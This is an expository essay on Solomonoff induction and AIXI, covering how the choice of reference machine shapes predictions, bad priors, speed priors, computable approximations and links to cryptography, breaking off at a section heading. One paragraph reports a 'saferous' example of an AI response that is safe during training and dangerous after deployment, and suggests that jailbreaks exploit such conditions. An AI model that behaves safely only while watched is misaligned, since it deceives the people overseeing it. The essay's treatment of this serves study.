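Every weight in Solomonoff induction depends on the length of a program, which in turn depends on the language it is written in. The theory doesn't specify which language, or reference machine, to use. A pattern that takes ten bits to describe on one machine might take a thousand on another, so its starting weight can differ enormously. The standard reply is that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, however much data arrive.

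### The invariance theorem

Universal machines can imitate each other, much as a laptop can run Python programs once it has a Python interpreter. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) credits Solomonoff with making this idea precise. To count as universal, U must be able to imitate any other machine V after reading some fixed string v. Given v and then any program p, U does whatever V would do with p alone. The string v is an interpreter for V, written in U's language.

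Suppose v is c bits long. If V can print an object x from a program of n bits, U can print it from n + c bits, so

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

If V is also universal, it has an interpreter for U, so the same inequality holds with the machines swapped, though the constant may differ. The two complexities of any object therefore differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter, a result called the invariance theorem. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, the theorem was among the findings in Solomonoff's November 1960 report that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, discussed prominently in April 1961.

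The theorem carries over to the universal prior. If U's input is a sequence of coin tosses, the first c tosses spell out v with probability 2<sup>−c</sup>, and U then behaves exactly like V fed with coin tosses. So U's prior gives every string at least 2<sup>−c</sup> times the probability that V's prior gives it, and its total log loss is at most c bits higher than that of V's prior. This is the basic regret bound with V's prior as the comparison predictor.

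Theorists usually don't pursue the choice of machine any further. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal* collects their remarks on it, including one that the choice is usually irrelevant because most results in the field hold only up to an added constant. But someone with limited data needs to know how large that constant is.

### An interpreter of 1,000 bits

Suppose the interpreter takes 1,000 bits. Switching from V to U then adds at most about 0.001 bits per symbol over a million symbols. If a 50-bit program on V prints the data, guessing with V's prior leads to at most 50 wrong guesses, and guessing with U's leads to at most 1,050. The difference is small over a million symbols, but the two priors can make different predictions for every symbol in a sequence of 900.

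To see how, build a string s of 900 bits by always adding the bit that U's prior considers less likely. Then define V as follows. If the input begins with 0, V prints s and then zeros forever. If the input begins with 1, V runs U on the rest of the input. V is universal because U is. To imitate V, U needs a copy of s, which takes 900 bits, and perhaps 100 bits of other instructions. (No program can find such strings in general, since M is uncomputable, but s is only a row of 900 bits, and some machine has it built in.)

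V's prior gives s a probability of at least 1/2, so it loses at most one bit over all 900 symbols. After ten symbols, it predicts every further symbol of s with more than 99.9% confidence. U's prior never gives the correct symbol a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least 900 bits. The invariance theorem limits its total loss to 1,001 bits, so it can lose at most 101 more once the zeros begin, even if they never end.

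The interpreters in this example have very different lengths. V needs only one extra bit to run any program written for U, so V's prior never does more than one bit worse than U's on any data. Yet choosing V makes the prior nearly certain about 900 future symbols.

Sterkenburg points out that it matters whether we choose the machines or the sequence first. If we fix two machines and then let the sequence grow, its complexities on the two machines, divided by its length, converge. If we fix the sequence first, the difference between its complexities on two machines chosen afterwards "can be literally anything". *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) analyzes a predictor trained on data generated with one machine and tested on data generated with another. The guarantee keeps the same form, but its constants grow exponentially with the length of the interpreter. With an interpreter of c bits,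 the weight of a single hypothesis can rise by a factor of up to 4<sup>c</sup>, which has 603 digits when c is 1,000.

### A machine that speaks of grue

Goodman's "grue" is the best-known example of how a prediction can depend on language. Emeralds are grue if those first observed before 2050 are green and those first observed later are blue. Suppose one reference machine has a short built-in instruction for "green" and another has one for "grue". Each can express the other's word by adding the date and a rule for switching colours, which takes 40 bits.

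| Hypothesis | Length on the green machine | Length on the grue machine |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 10 bits | 50 bits |
| All emeralds are grue | 50 bits | 10 bits |

The green machine gives odds of about a trillion to one that the first emerald of 2050 will be green, and the grue machine gives the same odds that it will be blue. Emeralds found before 2050 don't change these odds, because both hypotheses predict the same observations until then. If the new emerald is green, users of the grue machine incur a log loss of about 40 bits and then agree with users of the green machine. But other machines have 2051 or 2100 built in, and their users will not yet have incurred that loss.

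Goodman argued that the definitions of "green" and "grue" are symmetrical, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make it the more complicated word. An emerald is "bleen" if someone first observes it before 2050 and it is blue, or first observes it later and it is green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue until 2050 and bleen afterwards, and would think "green" was the word with a date in it. Luigi Scorzato observes that Goodman was asking why we count some statements as legitimate conjectures and not others that the same data support equally well, rather than asking for a proof that induction works. Scorzato finds our inability to explain this "much more disturbing" than our inability to justify expectations about the future.

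*The New Riddle of Induction*, an online forum post, proposes that a neutral perspective on colour exists, and that an agent can be highly confident, but never certain, that its own perspective is the neutral one. That may be how most people feel about "green". The proposal does not fully repair Solomonoff induction, because the agent's credence that its language is neutral has to come from some prior, and defining that prior requires choosing a reference machine.

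Ebtekar and colleagues give a version that matters for AI safety. In it, a response is "saferous" if it is safe while a certain condition holds and dangerous otherwise. The condition can be anything that holds throughout an AI system's training and fails once people start using the system. The training examples fit "saferous" exactly as well as "safe". Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most tricks for getting forbidden answers out of language models work by introducing such a condition.

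### Choosing the prior to fit the answer

A reference machine needs only one odd built-in term to give grue a short description. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter prove a lemma that allows much larger changes to the prior. Hutter and Muchnik's method of mixing another semimeasure into M works with any semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, even if that semimeasure gets almost all of the weight.

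Suppose someone wants particular probabilities for all 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. They write a program that assigns those probabilities and mix it with M, giving the program a weight of 0.999 and M a weight of 0.001. The mixture matches the chosen probabilities to within a tenth of a percentage point on every string. It is also universal and converges on every computable source. Its total log loss never exceeds M's by more than about 10 bits.

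The same trick can put any finite list of scientific theories in any order of simplicity, because a designer can choose a universal machine that gives the shortest codes to the theories they prefer. Collecting more data doesn't remove this freedom. After a trillion observations, there are still infinitely many universal machines on which the shortest program by far prints those observations followed by a 1, and infinitely many on which it prints them followed by a 0. This is consistent with convergence, which concerns a machine chosen before the data. But the theory can't be used to predict what follows those trillion observations until someone chooses a machine.

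One response is to accept only the predictions that are the same on every universal machine, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) does for its theory. For instance, on every universal machine, the probability of another 1 after n 1s tends to one as n grows. This restriction makes the theory objective, but limits it to statements about the long run. It can't predict the next observation, because for any particular n, some universal machine gives another 1 a very low probability.

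### AIXI and the fear of punishment

A bad choice of reference machine does limited damage to prediction because the source keeps emitting symbols regardless of what the predictor expects. But AIXI's actions affect the data it receives, and Leike and Hutter show that no invariance theorem can hold for it.

Leike and Hutter's main construction starts from any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that a program can carry out. They imagine an environment that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent departs from it even once, the environment gives zero reward forever, which they call going to hell. They call a prior that puts most of its weight on this environment a dogmatic prior.

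Suppose the hell environment has 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture, and the best possible value is 1. While the agent follows the policy, both predict the same percepts, so nothing it observes changes the 100-to-1 odds. If it departs from the policy, it can get reward only if it is not in the hell environment, which has a probability of 1/101. The expected value of departing is therefore at most 1/101, or just under 0.01, so the agent follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

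If AIXI's prior is dogmatic about always pulling the left of two levers, it never pulls the right one, even when the left pays 0.02 on average and the right pays 0.9. Leike and Hutter also consider a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit. With a prior that is dogmatic about a policy that gets one bit in three right, AIXI keeps following that policy because its average reward of 1/3 is high enough, although tossing a coin would earn 1/2. AIXI does learn to predict if it considers only the next reward, and they explain that the prospect of hell does not affect such a short-sighted agent.

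In these cases, AIXI's predictions of its future rewards under the policy it follows converge on the truth. Its error is about actions it never takes, so it never gets the evidence that would correct it. In environments where no mistake is permanent, the best policy under any such prior eventually does as well as possible, provided the agent plans ever further ahead. But AIXI has to allow for all computable environments, and many of those contain traps.

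AIXI gets the highest intelligence score only if the agent and the test use the same reference machine. If they use different machines, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. An agent that does nothing can get nearly the highest possible score if the test uses a suitable machine. An older defence of AIXI was that it is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy there are environments that give it high reward and other policies low reward. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with Hutter's earlier description of it as the most intelligent "unbiased" agent.

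With extra exploration, an agent can eventually perform well whatever its prior. One such agent, BayesExp, eventually performs as well as possible on average over time, whichever reference machine it starts with. Leike and Hutter warn that it does this by trying actions it has good reason to think are disastrous.

### The search for a natural machine

Most people would call the machines in these examples unnatural and would like a rule that excludes them. One possible rule accepts a machine only if it and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short interpreter.

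A limit on interpreter length would also exclude another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the indifference prior, which concerns an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Every program on the bad machine begins with m bits that scramble the agent's m actions before they reach the environment. Averaged over all scramblings, every action leads to the same expected rewards, so AIXI has no reason to prefer any of them. The interpreter is long because the bad machine needs m extra bits to imitate the standard one, which is a million bits for a lifetime of a million steps.

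The dogmatic prior satisfies the same limit much more easily. By Leike and Hutter's figures, its machine can imitate the standard one with about 7 extra bits if the threshold for obeying is 0.01. In the other direction, the interpreter needs little more than a description of the standard machine and of the policy, and "always pull the left lever" has a short description. So two machines can be close by this measure and still produce completely different behaviour. Leike and Hutter's more basic objection is that requiring short interpreters just moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

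In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard machine. He reasoned that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate. His process starts with any universal computer reading random bits. If the bits happen to form an interpreter for another computer, the process continues from that one. A computer with short interpreters on many others would come up often. If the share of time spent on each computer settled to a fixed value, those shares would be natural weights, and averaging the computers' priors with them would give a universal prior that depends on no particular machine.

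Müller proved that no such fixed shares exist for the set of all computers. He also found a physical interpretation of this failure, which he takes to suggest that every other attempt to remove the constants must fail. The process can work for some smaller classes of computers, which removes part of the dependence on the reference machine, but someone still has to choose the class.

Averaging over all machines doesn't help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior over machines on top of the usual prior over programs, and proves that if the prior over machines includes all the universal ones, this produces exactly the same family of priors as before. Choosing weights for the machines therefore leaves as much freedom as choosing a single machine. The paper concludes that a useful class of natural machines can't allow arbitrary weights on universal machines or mixtures.

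### The information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues no longer look for absolute simplicity. They begin with a puzzle about functions from the 19 numbers 0 to 18 to the same 19 numbers. Someone learns that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to guess f(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit the three facts, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer. Nearly everyone guesses f(x) = x, so that f(0) = 0. But another function fits too:

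$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

Here "mod 19" means keeping only the remainder after division by 19. This function gives f(0) = 9.

A statistician might answer that straight lines form a class of only 361 functions, while cubic formulas form a class of 130,321, which makes it too easy to find one that fits. But the second function also belongs to a class of 361, which contains every formula consisting of x³ − 4x² plus a linear part. That class looks tailored to the data, but the two classes have the same formal standing, so we still need to explain why it looks that way.

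Past experience alone can't supply the missing reason. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a random function. Over three days, creatures die if they fail to return 4 for 4, then 8 for 8, then 11 for 11. On the fourth day the survivors face a new number, and only one in 19 gets it right, the same fraction as if there had been no selection. Learning which kinds of function tend to be right is itself a learning problem with the same difficulty.

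Ebtekar and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, address this problem by asking which methods a predictor could actually have used. People mind doing worse than a method they could have looked up, but not doing worse than a forecaster who somehow has the answers built in. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore replace simplicity with accessibility, and measure how inaccessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it. For a person with no library, the shortest pointer to *Hamlet* is more or less the whole text. For a person with an internet connection it is a one-line command, and for someone who knows the play by heart it is the title.

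A predictor's information vantage point is all the information it already has. Formally, this is a universal machine U with an extra tape, q, that any program can read. The tape might hold a snapshot of the whole Web. Feeding this machine coin tosses gives the universal prior relative to q, written M<sup>q</sup>. A program of a few dozen bits can then use an enormous file on the tape if it specifies the file's location. The choice of programming language should therefore matter less, because the tape can hold interpreters for every language people have, and a program needs only an interpreter's address to use it.

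### What a better rival must already know

The main result, their Theorem 3, compares M<sup>q</sup> with any rival predictor, where p is the rival's code, μ<sub>p</sub> its predictions, and L the total log loss on data x:

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \;\le\; \log\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)} + \text{constant}$$

The left side is the regret. M<sup>p,q</sup> is the universal prior for a machine that can read both the rival's code and q, so the logarithm on the right is the number of bits of log loss that reading the code would save. Ebtekar and colleagues treat this as the amount of information about the data that is available from the rival's code but not from q. The constant depends only on U.

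A universal machine with the rival's code p on its tape needs only a short instruction to run it, so its prior is at most a constant number of bits worse than the rival. Adding q to the tape makes it worse by at most another constant, because a short instruction can make the machine ignore q. So M<sup>p,q</sup> does about as well as the rival or better. M<sup>p,q</sup> differs from M<sup>q</sup> only in having access to p, so the logarithm measures exactly how much p helps.

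This limit can be much tighter than the length of the rival's program. Suppose a forecaster's code contains a million random bits, which it uses to run simulations, and a secret list of the winners of 40 future matches. The limit based on program length would allow a regret of more than a million bits. But the random bits contain no information about the matches, and the list contains at most 40 bits of information about them. If everything else in the code is already available from q, the regret is at most about 40 bits plus the constant.

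A second theorem limits how much information about the data someone could design into a rival predictor. Suppose a design procedure adds 200 bits of new code to what is in q and can use any number of random bits. On average, the predictors it produces contain at most 200 bits of information about the data, up to a constant. If human designers are computable processes working from what they know, they can't create information about unseen data either.

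In the puzzle about 19 numbers, the second function has 4, 8 and 11 written into its formula. Specifying three numbers out of 19 takes about 10 bits, and a predictor that favoured this function before seeing the examples would have needed those bits in its code. If the function were correct, under Theorem 3 those bits would count as information the predictor already had. The function f(x) = x doesn't require these extra bits, and a program can select it after the first example.

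Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem holds only for log loss. Dai's example of an opponent who always emits the less likely bit still applies to outright guesses of 0 or 1.

### Human records inside the ideal

The reply still requires choosing a machine. Ebtekar and colleagues note that if the information in q is finite, one can build it into another universal machine, and M<sup>q</sup> is then ordinary Solomonoff induction on that machine. Their reason for preferring that machine over others is that it contains the information the predictor has. They still need an underlying bare machine U, which they describe as a "Schelling point", an option that people can converge on because each expects the others to. They suggest choosing a U that is easy to build from physics and keeps the constants small.

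For people, the vantage point includes genetic inheritance, education, life experience and culture, so human concepts have short descriptions. Suppose two concepts would each take 500 bits to write out on the bare machine, but one is named in every encyclopedia, so a machine with this background can specify it with a 20-bit pointer. The familiar concept then starts with 2<sup>480</sup> times the weight of the other. If the unfamiliar one predicts better by a tenth of a bit per symbol, it needs 4,800 symbols to catch up, whereas on the bare machine it would have been ahead from the start.

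The arrangement of the records matters as well as their content. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the Library of Babel from Jorge Luis Borges's story, which contains every possible book of 410 pages. Directions to a particular book would be as complex as its text, so the library is useless unless the librarians single out some books, for instance by placing *Hamlet* on an altar. Similarly, the short addresses in an information vantage point lead to whatever people chose to name, index and repeat.

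The vantage point handles grue in the same way. If a program could find interpreters for the green machine and the grue machine in q with equally few bits, M<sup>q</sup> would give about even odds on the colour of the first emerald of 2050. But in real human records, "green" is everywhere and "grue" appears mostly in discussions of Goodman, so a program can find "green" with fewer bits. This is very close to Goodman's own explanation, that "green" is entrenched in our language. The vantage point lets us measure entrenchment precisely, but the measure still comes from human habits of speech.

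Human records can't trap a predictor the way a dogmatic prior traps AIXI, because every computable hypothesis keeps some weight and a program needs only a short instruction to ignore the tape. So M<sup>q</sup> never does more than a constant number of bits worse than the prior without records, even if the records are full of errors. Some of what the records contain may not be especially human. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that with unlimited computing power even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, though they leave open how much of that design is a historical accident. A later vantage point certainly adds information that nobody could have calculated, such as readings from new telescopes and unpredictable developments in art and politics.

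Keeping the records on the tape has another drawback: M<sup>q</sup> can then look things up in them but doesn't have to learn from them as evidence. After a predictor has received n zeros as data, its probability for a 1 tends to zero as n grows. If the same zeros are on the tape instead and prediction starts afresh, that probability stays above some fixed level however many zeros the tape holds. Feeding in the records as past data avoids this, but then the predictor starts from the bare machine's prior, so how it generalizes from the records depends on that machine.

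A supporter of the ideal can therefore leave the tape empty and choose U on physical grounds. The resulting predictor starts with almost nothing human, but it may lose badly, for a long time, to anyone with a library. Alternatively, the supporter can fill the tape with human records. No realistic rival will then beat the predictor by much, but its early judgements about which patterns to expect will come largely from the people who wrote those records.

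## What do computable approximations keep of the ideal's guarantees?

A reference machine defines a predictor that no computer can run, whether or not its tape includes human records. To get predictions in time to use them, people have to exclude or discount some programs. They can limit program length and running time, or give slow programs less weight. Hutter's computable version of AIXI also searches for mathematical proofs. Each of these methods still guarantees success against some class of rivals, but the class is smaller than the ideal's.

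### Limits on length and running time

The simplest approximation runs every program of up to L bits. Each program reads the data so far and has T steps to output a probability that the next symbol is a 1. If it doesn't finish in time, the predictor uses one half. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the minus its length, in a code where no program is the beginning of another. The forecast is the weighted average of the programs' probabilities. After every symbol, the predictor multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program assigned to the symbol.

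The programs have to output probabilities because there are only finitely many of them. If each one printed a single fixed sequence, a run of coin tosses would soon eliminate them all. M doesn't have this problem, since its inputs can be endlessly long.

The same regret bound holds for the programs that remain, because Sterkenburg's proof works for a mixture over any pool of predictors. If a 25-bit program always meets the deadline, the mixture's total loss is never more than 25 bits above that program's.

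Each extra bit of allowed program length doubles the computing time. There are about two billion strings of up to 30 bits, and running each for a million steps would take a computer that performs a trillion steps per second about 36 minutes per symbol. With a limit of 60 bits, it would take about 73,000 years. Useful scientific models usually take far more than 60 bits to write down.

The time limit also excludes some very short programs. Suppose a 25-bit program prints the true sequence but needs n steps to compute the nth symbol. If the limit is a million steps, the program prints the first million symbols in time but none after that. Unless a faster program prints the same symbols, the approximation then loses a pattern it had already learned, while M would keep predicting it. The limit also excludes the program from Putnam's argument, which runs the whole approximation and prints whichever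 bit the approximation assigns the lower probability. That program has to run all the others first, so it always exceeds the limit.

The time limit can grow with the data. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk that limits the time for calculating the probability of n symbols to a polynomial, such as n², chosen before seeing the data. The method also limits how much of a program the calculation may read. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. But if the limit is n², the guarantee doesn't cover a source that needs n³ steps.

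A clever choice of deadline cannot restore full coverage either. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that very powerful computable predictors must be complex, even with unlimited data and computing time. To include every 1,000-bit program that ever answers, the deadline T must exceed the running time of the slowest. Any program that calculates such a T must itself be roughly 1,000 bits or longer, because knowing T is enough to work out which of the 1,000-bit programs halt. A deadline with a short description, such as 10<sup>100</sup> steps, therefore leaves out some of the slow programs.

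### Charging for time

Schmidhuber's speed prior, published in 2002, sets no fixed time limit on programs. It is defined by a procedure that runs them in phases. In phase i, every program of length l up to i bits runs for 2^(i − l) steps. In phase 10, for example, a three-bit program gets 128 steps and a nine-bit program gets two. Every program eventually gets as much time as it needs, but long or slow programs finish in later phases, which have less weight in the prior.

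Filan and colleagues proposed a variant with a simpler formula:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,\to\,x}\frac{2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sum runs over the programs p that print x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to do so. Doubling a program's running time therefore halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length. A 20-bit program that takes a billion steps has about the same weight as a 40-bit program that takes a thousand. Under M, the first would weigh a million times as much as the second. Schmidhuber's version equals, up to a constant factor, the same sum with each program's length counted twice.

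The penalty for running time also changes the relative weights of hypotheses. When two programs print the same data, their relative weights under M never change. Under the variant, if one program takes n² steps to print n symbols and the other takes n³, the slower one's relative weight falls by a factor of a million over the first million symbols. The fastest programs end up with nearly all the weight, although the data are no evidence that the faster mechanism is the real one.

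The speed prior is computable, but its guarantee no longer limits regret to a constant. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n symbols in n² steps. The speed prior's total log loss is then at most 100 + 2 log₂ n bits, which is about 140 bits after a million symbols and 160 after a billion, while M's limit would stay at 100. The same limits apply to the number of wrong guesses. If the program instead takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, the speed prior's limit is 100 + n bits, which is more than the n bits lost by giving every symbol a probability of one half. The guarantee is therefore not useful for sequences that take exponential time to compute, even if their programs are short.

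The two versions have different strengths:

| | Schmidhuber's prior | Filan and colleagues' variant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guesses on a fixed sequence computable in polynomial time | Grow at most like log n | Grow at most like log n |
| Random sources with probabilities that are quick to estimate | No useful bound known | Extra expected loss of at most the order of √(n log n) |
| Time to approximate the prior for any string | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
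| Time to do so along a sequence computable in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential |

Both algorithms run in phases until the programs they haven't found can contribute too little to matter. After k phases of Schmidhuber's procedure, those programs contribute at most 2<sup>−k</sup>. For the variant, the best bound is about 2/k, so the search has to run far longer. For a 20-bit string, ignoring smaller factors, Schmidhuber's prior might need 40 phases and about 90 trillion steps, while the variant might need two million phases and a number of steps more than 600,000 digits long.

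No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either prior to within a fixed percentage on every string. Putnam's argument applies again. If such an approximation existed, a fast program could use it to print a sequence that the approximation fails to predict, but both priors learn to predict every sequence that a fast program can print.

### A computable AIXI

Hutter's computable agent, AIXItl, is named for its limits on time, t, and program length, l. It relies on proofs because it can't safely test every policy, since a bad one might do permanent harm. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward expected under AIXI's universal mixture. A program could win every comparison if its estimates were too high, so AIXItl admits only programs that provably never overestimate this reward.

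1. Before acting, search all proofs up to a chosen length for proofs that some program never claims more than its true expected reward.
2. Keep the admitted programs of at most l bits.
3. At every step, run each of them for at most t steps, and count the claim of any program that doesn't finish as zero.
4. Take the action recommended by the program with the highest claim.

The agent's claim is therefore always at least as high as the claim of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. Since no admitted program overstates its expected reward, a high claim means that the universal mixture expects at least that much reward. But the guarantee doesn't cover good policies that lack high, provable claims. A program that plays chess superbly but always claims an expected reward of zero is easy to certify, yet AIXItl will never prefer it to a mediocre player with a modest, provable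 claim.

AIXItl takes on the order of 2<sup>l</sup> times t steps to choose each action, about as many as the simple mixture with the same limits, and the time for its initial search grows exponentially with the length of the proofs. It shows that a computable agent can have a guarantee of this general kind, but nobody could run it with limits large enough to be useful.

### Neth's dilemma

Suppose a cipher with a 900-bit secret key generates the data. On machine A, the cipher is a built-in instruction, and the program that prints the sequence takes 950 bits. On machine B, the program has to include code for the cipher and takes 1,100 bits. Two people build approximations, one on each machine, with programs limited to 1,000 bits and enough time to run the cipher.

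The approximation on machine A learns the sequence after at most 950 wrong guesses. The approximation on machine B leaves out the program needed to predict the sequence, and if the cipher is secure, no other program within its limits predicts much better than a coin toss. A short program could try every possible key, but with up to 2<sup>900</sup> keys, it could not finish within any realistic time limit. The person using machine A is soon nearly certain of every new symbol, while the person using machine B keeps giving each symbol a probability close to one half. More data don't help, because the missing program never enters the mixture. With the full universal prior, the person using machine B would make at most 1,100 wrong guesses.

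The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that this possibility creates a dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff induction, and Sterkenburg endorses the underlying point. When critics say the choice of reference machine is arbitrary, defenders answer that universal priors on different machines almost surely converge, because each dominates the other. When critics say an uncomputable method is useless, defenders answer that people can use a computable approximation.

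Neth's argument combines these two answers with Putnam's result. Every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different priors can exclude different sequences. One approximation may then give probability zero to a sequence to which another gives positive probability, and the condition that guaranteed convergence fails. The appeal to convergence therefore works only for the uncomputable ideal, and anyone who uses an approximation must defend the choice of machine and cut-off in some other way.

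People and AI systems act on what they can calculate. Defenders might say that M is still their real opinion and that the approximation is only a way to calculate it, but it's hard to see what would make M their opinion if a computable rule produces everything they say and do. Defenders might also require everyone to use approximations that exclude the same sequences. Convergence would then return, but only because everyone had agreed on an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability.

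Despite the dilemma, two approximations will converge on each other if the true source is in both pools, because both mixtures converge on that source. In the cipher example, an interpreter for machine A takes 150 bits on machine B. Raising B's limit from 1,000 bits to 1,150, and allowing some extra time, lets B's approximation include everything in A's. B's log loss can then exceed A's by at most 150 bits on any data. A version of the invariance theorem thus holds when an approximation is compared with others that have somewhat smaller budgets. It doesn't cover two people with equal budgets and different machines, so Neth's argument applies fully to them.

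### Is "approximate the ideal" empty advice?

Sterkenburg's objection that any computable predictor counts as an approximation relies on a specially built machine. For example, a predictor might always give a 1 a probability of 99%, whatever the data. One can build a universal machine that runs this predictor if the input starts with 0, and requires every other program to start with a thousand 1s. If programs are limited to 1,000 bits, this predictor is the only hypothesis. As the limit rises, the approximation includes all the other hypotheses and approaches a universal prior.

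Describing machine learning as progress towards Solomonoff induction therefore rules nothing out, since any methods researchers had developed would fit the description. Sterkenburg separately considers whether researchers should aim for the ideal. He argues that an approximation at any finite stage has already lost the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. The theory doesn't determine which approximations do better in the short term, and any argument for one of them looks like an argument for an ordinary inductive bias, an assumption that suits some data and not others.

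A defender can answer the first part by fixing the machine in advance and stating the goal in terms of regret. Whatever the data, a good method should lose at most a few bits more than the best predictor within given limits on length and time. As computers improve, the limits rise and the method is measured against more predictors. The stubborn predictor fails this test immediately on any ordinary machine, because it loses more than six bits per symbol on a row of zeros, while a very short program loses none. The advice therefore does rule something out, although it still depends on the machine.

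It also leaves open how to divide a computing budget between program length and running time. With 2<sup>50</sup> steps per symbol, one could run all programs of up to about 30 bits for a million steps each, or all programs of up to about 20 bits for a billion steps each. Both choices approach the ideal as the budget grows. The speed prior avoids the choice by trying every division of the budget at once, but this biases it towards sources for which one bit of program length trades off against a doubling of running time.

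Ebtekar and colleagues, who list Neth and Sterkenburg among the critics of their position, present Solomonoff induction as a formal optimum in the limit of infinite computing power rather than a practical algorithm. They also give a reason to take seriously the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, which Sterkenburg finds shallow. They cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed in 2019 that building human ideas about thinking into AI systems has not worked in the long run. In computer vision, networks that assumed little beyond a few symmetries of images overtook systems with hand-designed features, and methods with even weaker assumptions have since largely replaced those networks. This history supports broad hypothesis classes, but it doesn't show that researchers needed Solomonoff's theory to find them.

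### Fast prediction and secure codes

Running billions of programs one after another is a crude way to predict, and a cleverer algorithm might get the same results much faster. Complexity theory links this possibility to one-way functions, on which the security of modern cryptography depends. A one-way function is easy to calculate, but given a typical output, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces it. Nobody has proved that such functions exist.

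In 1990, Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin studied a task they called universal extrapolation. A polynomial-time machine reads coin tosses and prints data. Given the first part of the output, the predictor has to sample a continuation with the right probabilities. According to *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), they showed that universal extrapolation is infeasible if and only if one-way functions exist.

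In one direction, it is easy to calculate a machine's output from its coin tosses. Anyone who could reverse that calculation, choosing at random with equal chances among the coin tosses that fit the data so far, could extrapolate the data by letting the machine run on. In the other direction, a one-way function can be used to stretch a short secret key into a long sequence that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. An efficient extrapolator would predict that sequence better than chance and so distinguish it from coin tosses, which means it cannot exist if one-way functions do.

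If one-way functions exist, no efficient predictor can learn the cipher in the earlier example, even though a short, fast program generates every symbol. M would learn the sequence after about a thousand mistakes. An efficient predictor could collect far more data than that and still do hardly better than a coin toss. A predictor would need exponential time to achieve the ideal's guarantee on such data.

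To study what would make efficient universal prediction possible, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, replace M with a time-bounded version, which feeds coin tosses to a universal machine and stops it after t steps. For any source with an s-bit program that runs fast enough, this version gives every string at least 2 to the minus O(s) times the source's probability, where O(s) means at most a constant multiple of s. The time-bounded version therefore still dominates these sources, but calculating its predictions may take too long.

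Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima proved in 2026 that if an efficient algorithm could distinguish strings that have a short, fast program from strings that have no short program at all, then a polynomial-time predictor could get close to the true probabilities of every such source at most positions in the data. Sampling a continuation directly can take exponential time when the data have a short program that takes a long time to produce them. Their predictor therefore divides the data into blocks, gives the earlier blocks to the programs as a reference text, and conditions only on the recent symbols of the current block. They prove that this makes sampling fast at most positions while keeping the predictions accurate.

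The theorem requires a much longer record than the bound for unlimited computing time. To get probabilities within 0.1 of the true ones at 90% of positions for a source of 1,000 bits, the bound requires about a million one-bit observations and the theorem requires about 100 trillion, ignoring constants and logarithms. Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem. The condition must be false if one-way functions exist, because the resulting predictor would break them. Goldberg and colleagues see no conflict between this and the success of practical machine learning, which doesn't have to work on every source that a fast program can produce.

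Some prediction tasks remain feasible even if codes are secure. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that sees a series of items and must label each one before learning the correct label. The items can depend on one another in complicated ways, as long as some unknown process produces them within a fixed polynomial time limit. The same rule, drawn from a known class, determines every label. For example, the items might be daily temperatures, and the label might say whether each one exceeds an unknown threshold.

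A single algorithm can provably learn the labels under every process with limited computing time, provided the class of rules has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible combination. For temperature thresholds it is one, because no threshold labels the colder of two days "above" and the warmer one "below". An opponent who chooses the temperatures freely can still make any learner fail on thresholds, but a process with limited computing time can't do this indefinitely, and the share of wrong labels tends to zero.

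The algorithm uses a time-bounded universal distribution as a simulator. It draws complete sequences of items by running random programs for a limited time, which is easy, and uses them to work out which rules would behave differently on typical data. It never has to predict the next item, which would require sampling continuations of the data already seen. Voitovych and colleagues show that this is hard if one-way functions exist. So the learner can get nearly all the labels right even though it can't predict the items themselves. The result holds only if some rule in the class fits the labels exactly. Otherwise, samples of complete sequences are not enough, and even for some classes with a VC dimension of one, the gap between the number of mistakes made by any learner that relies on them and the number made by the best rule can keep growing at a steady rate.

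## Do trained neural networks approximate universal induction?

Approximating Solomonoff induction by running programs one after another is too slow for all but the shortest programs. Neural networks offer another way. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower its log loss on a set of examples. The trained network can then make each prediction very quickly. If the examples come from random programs, the network may learn to predict roughly what M would, without running any programs itself.

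### Training on the output of random programs

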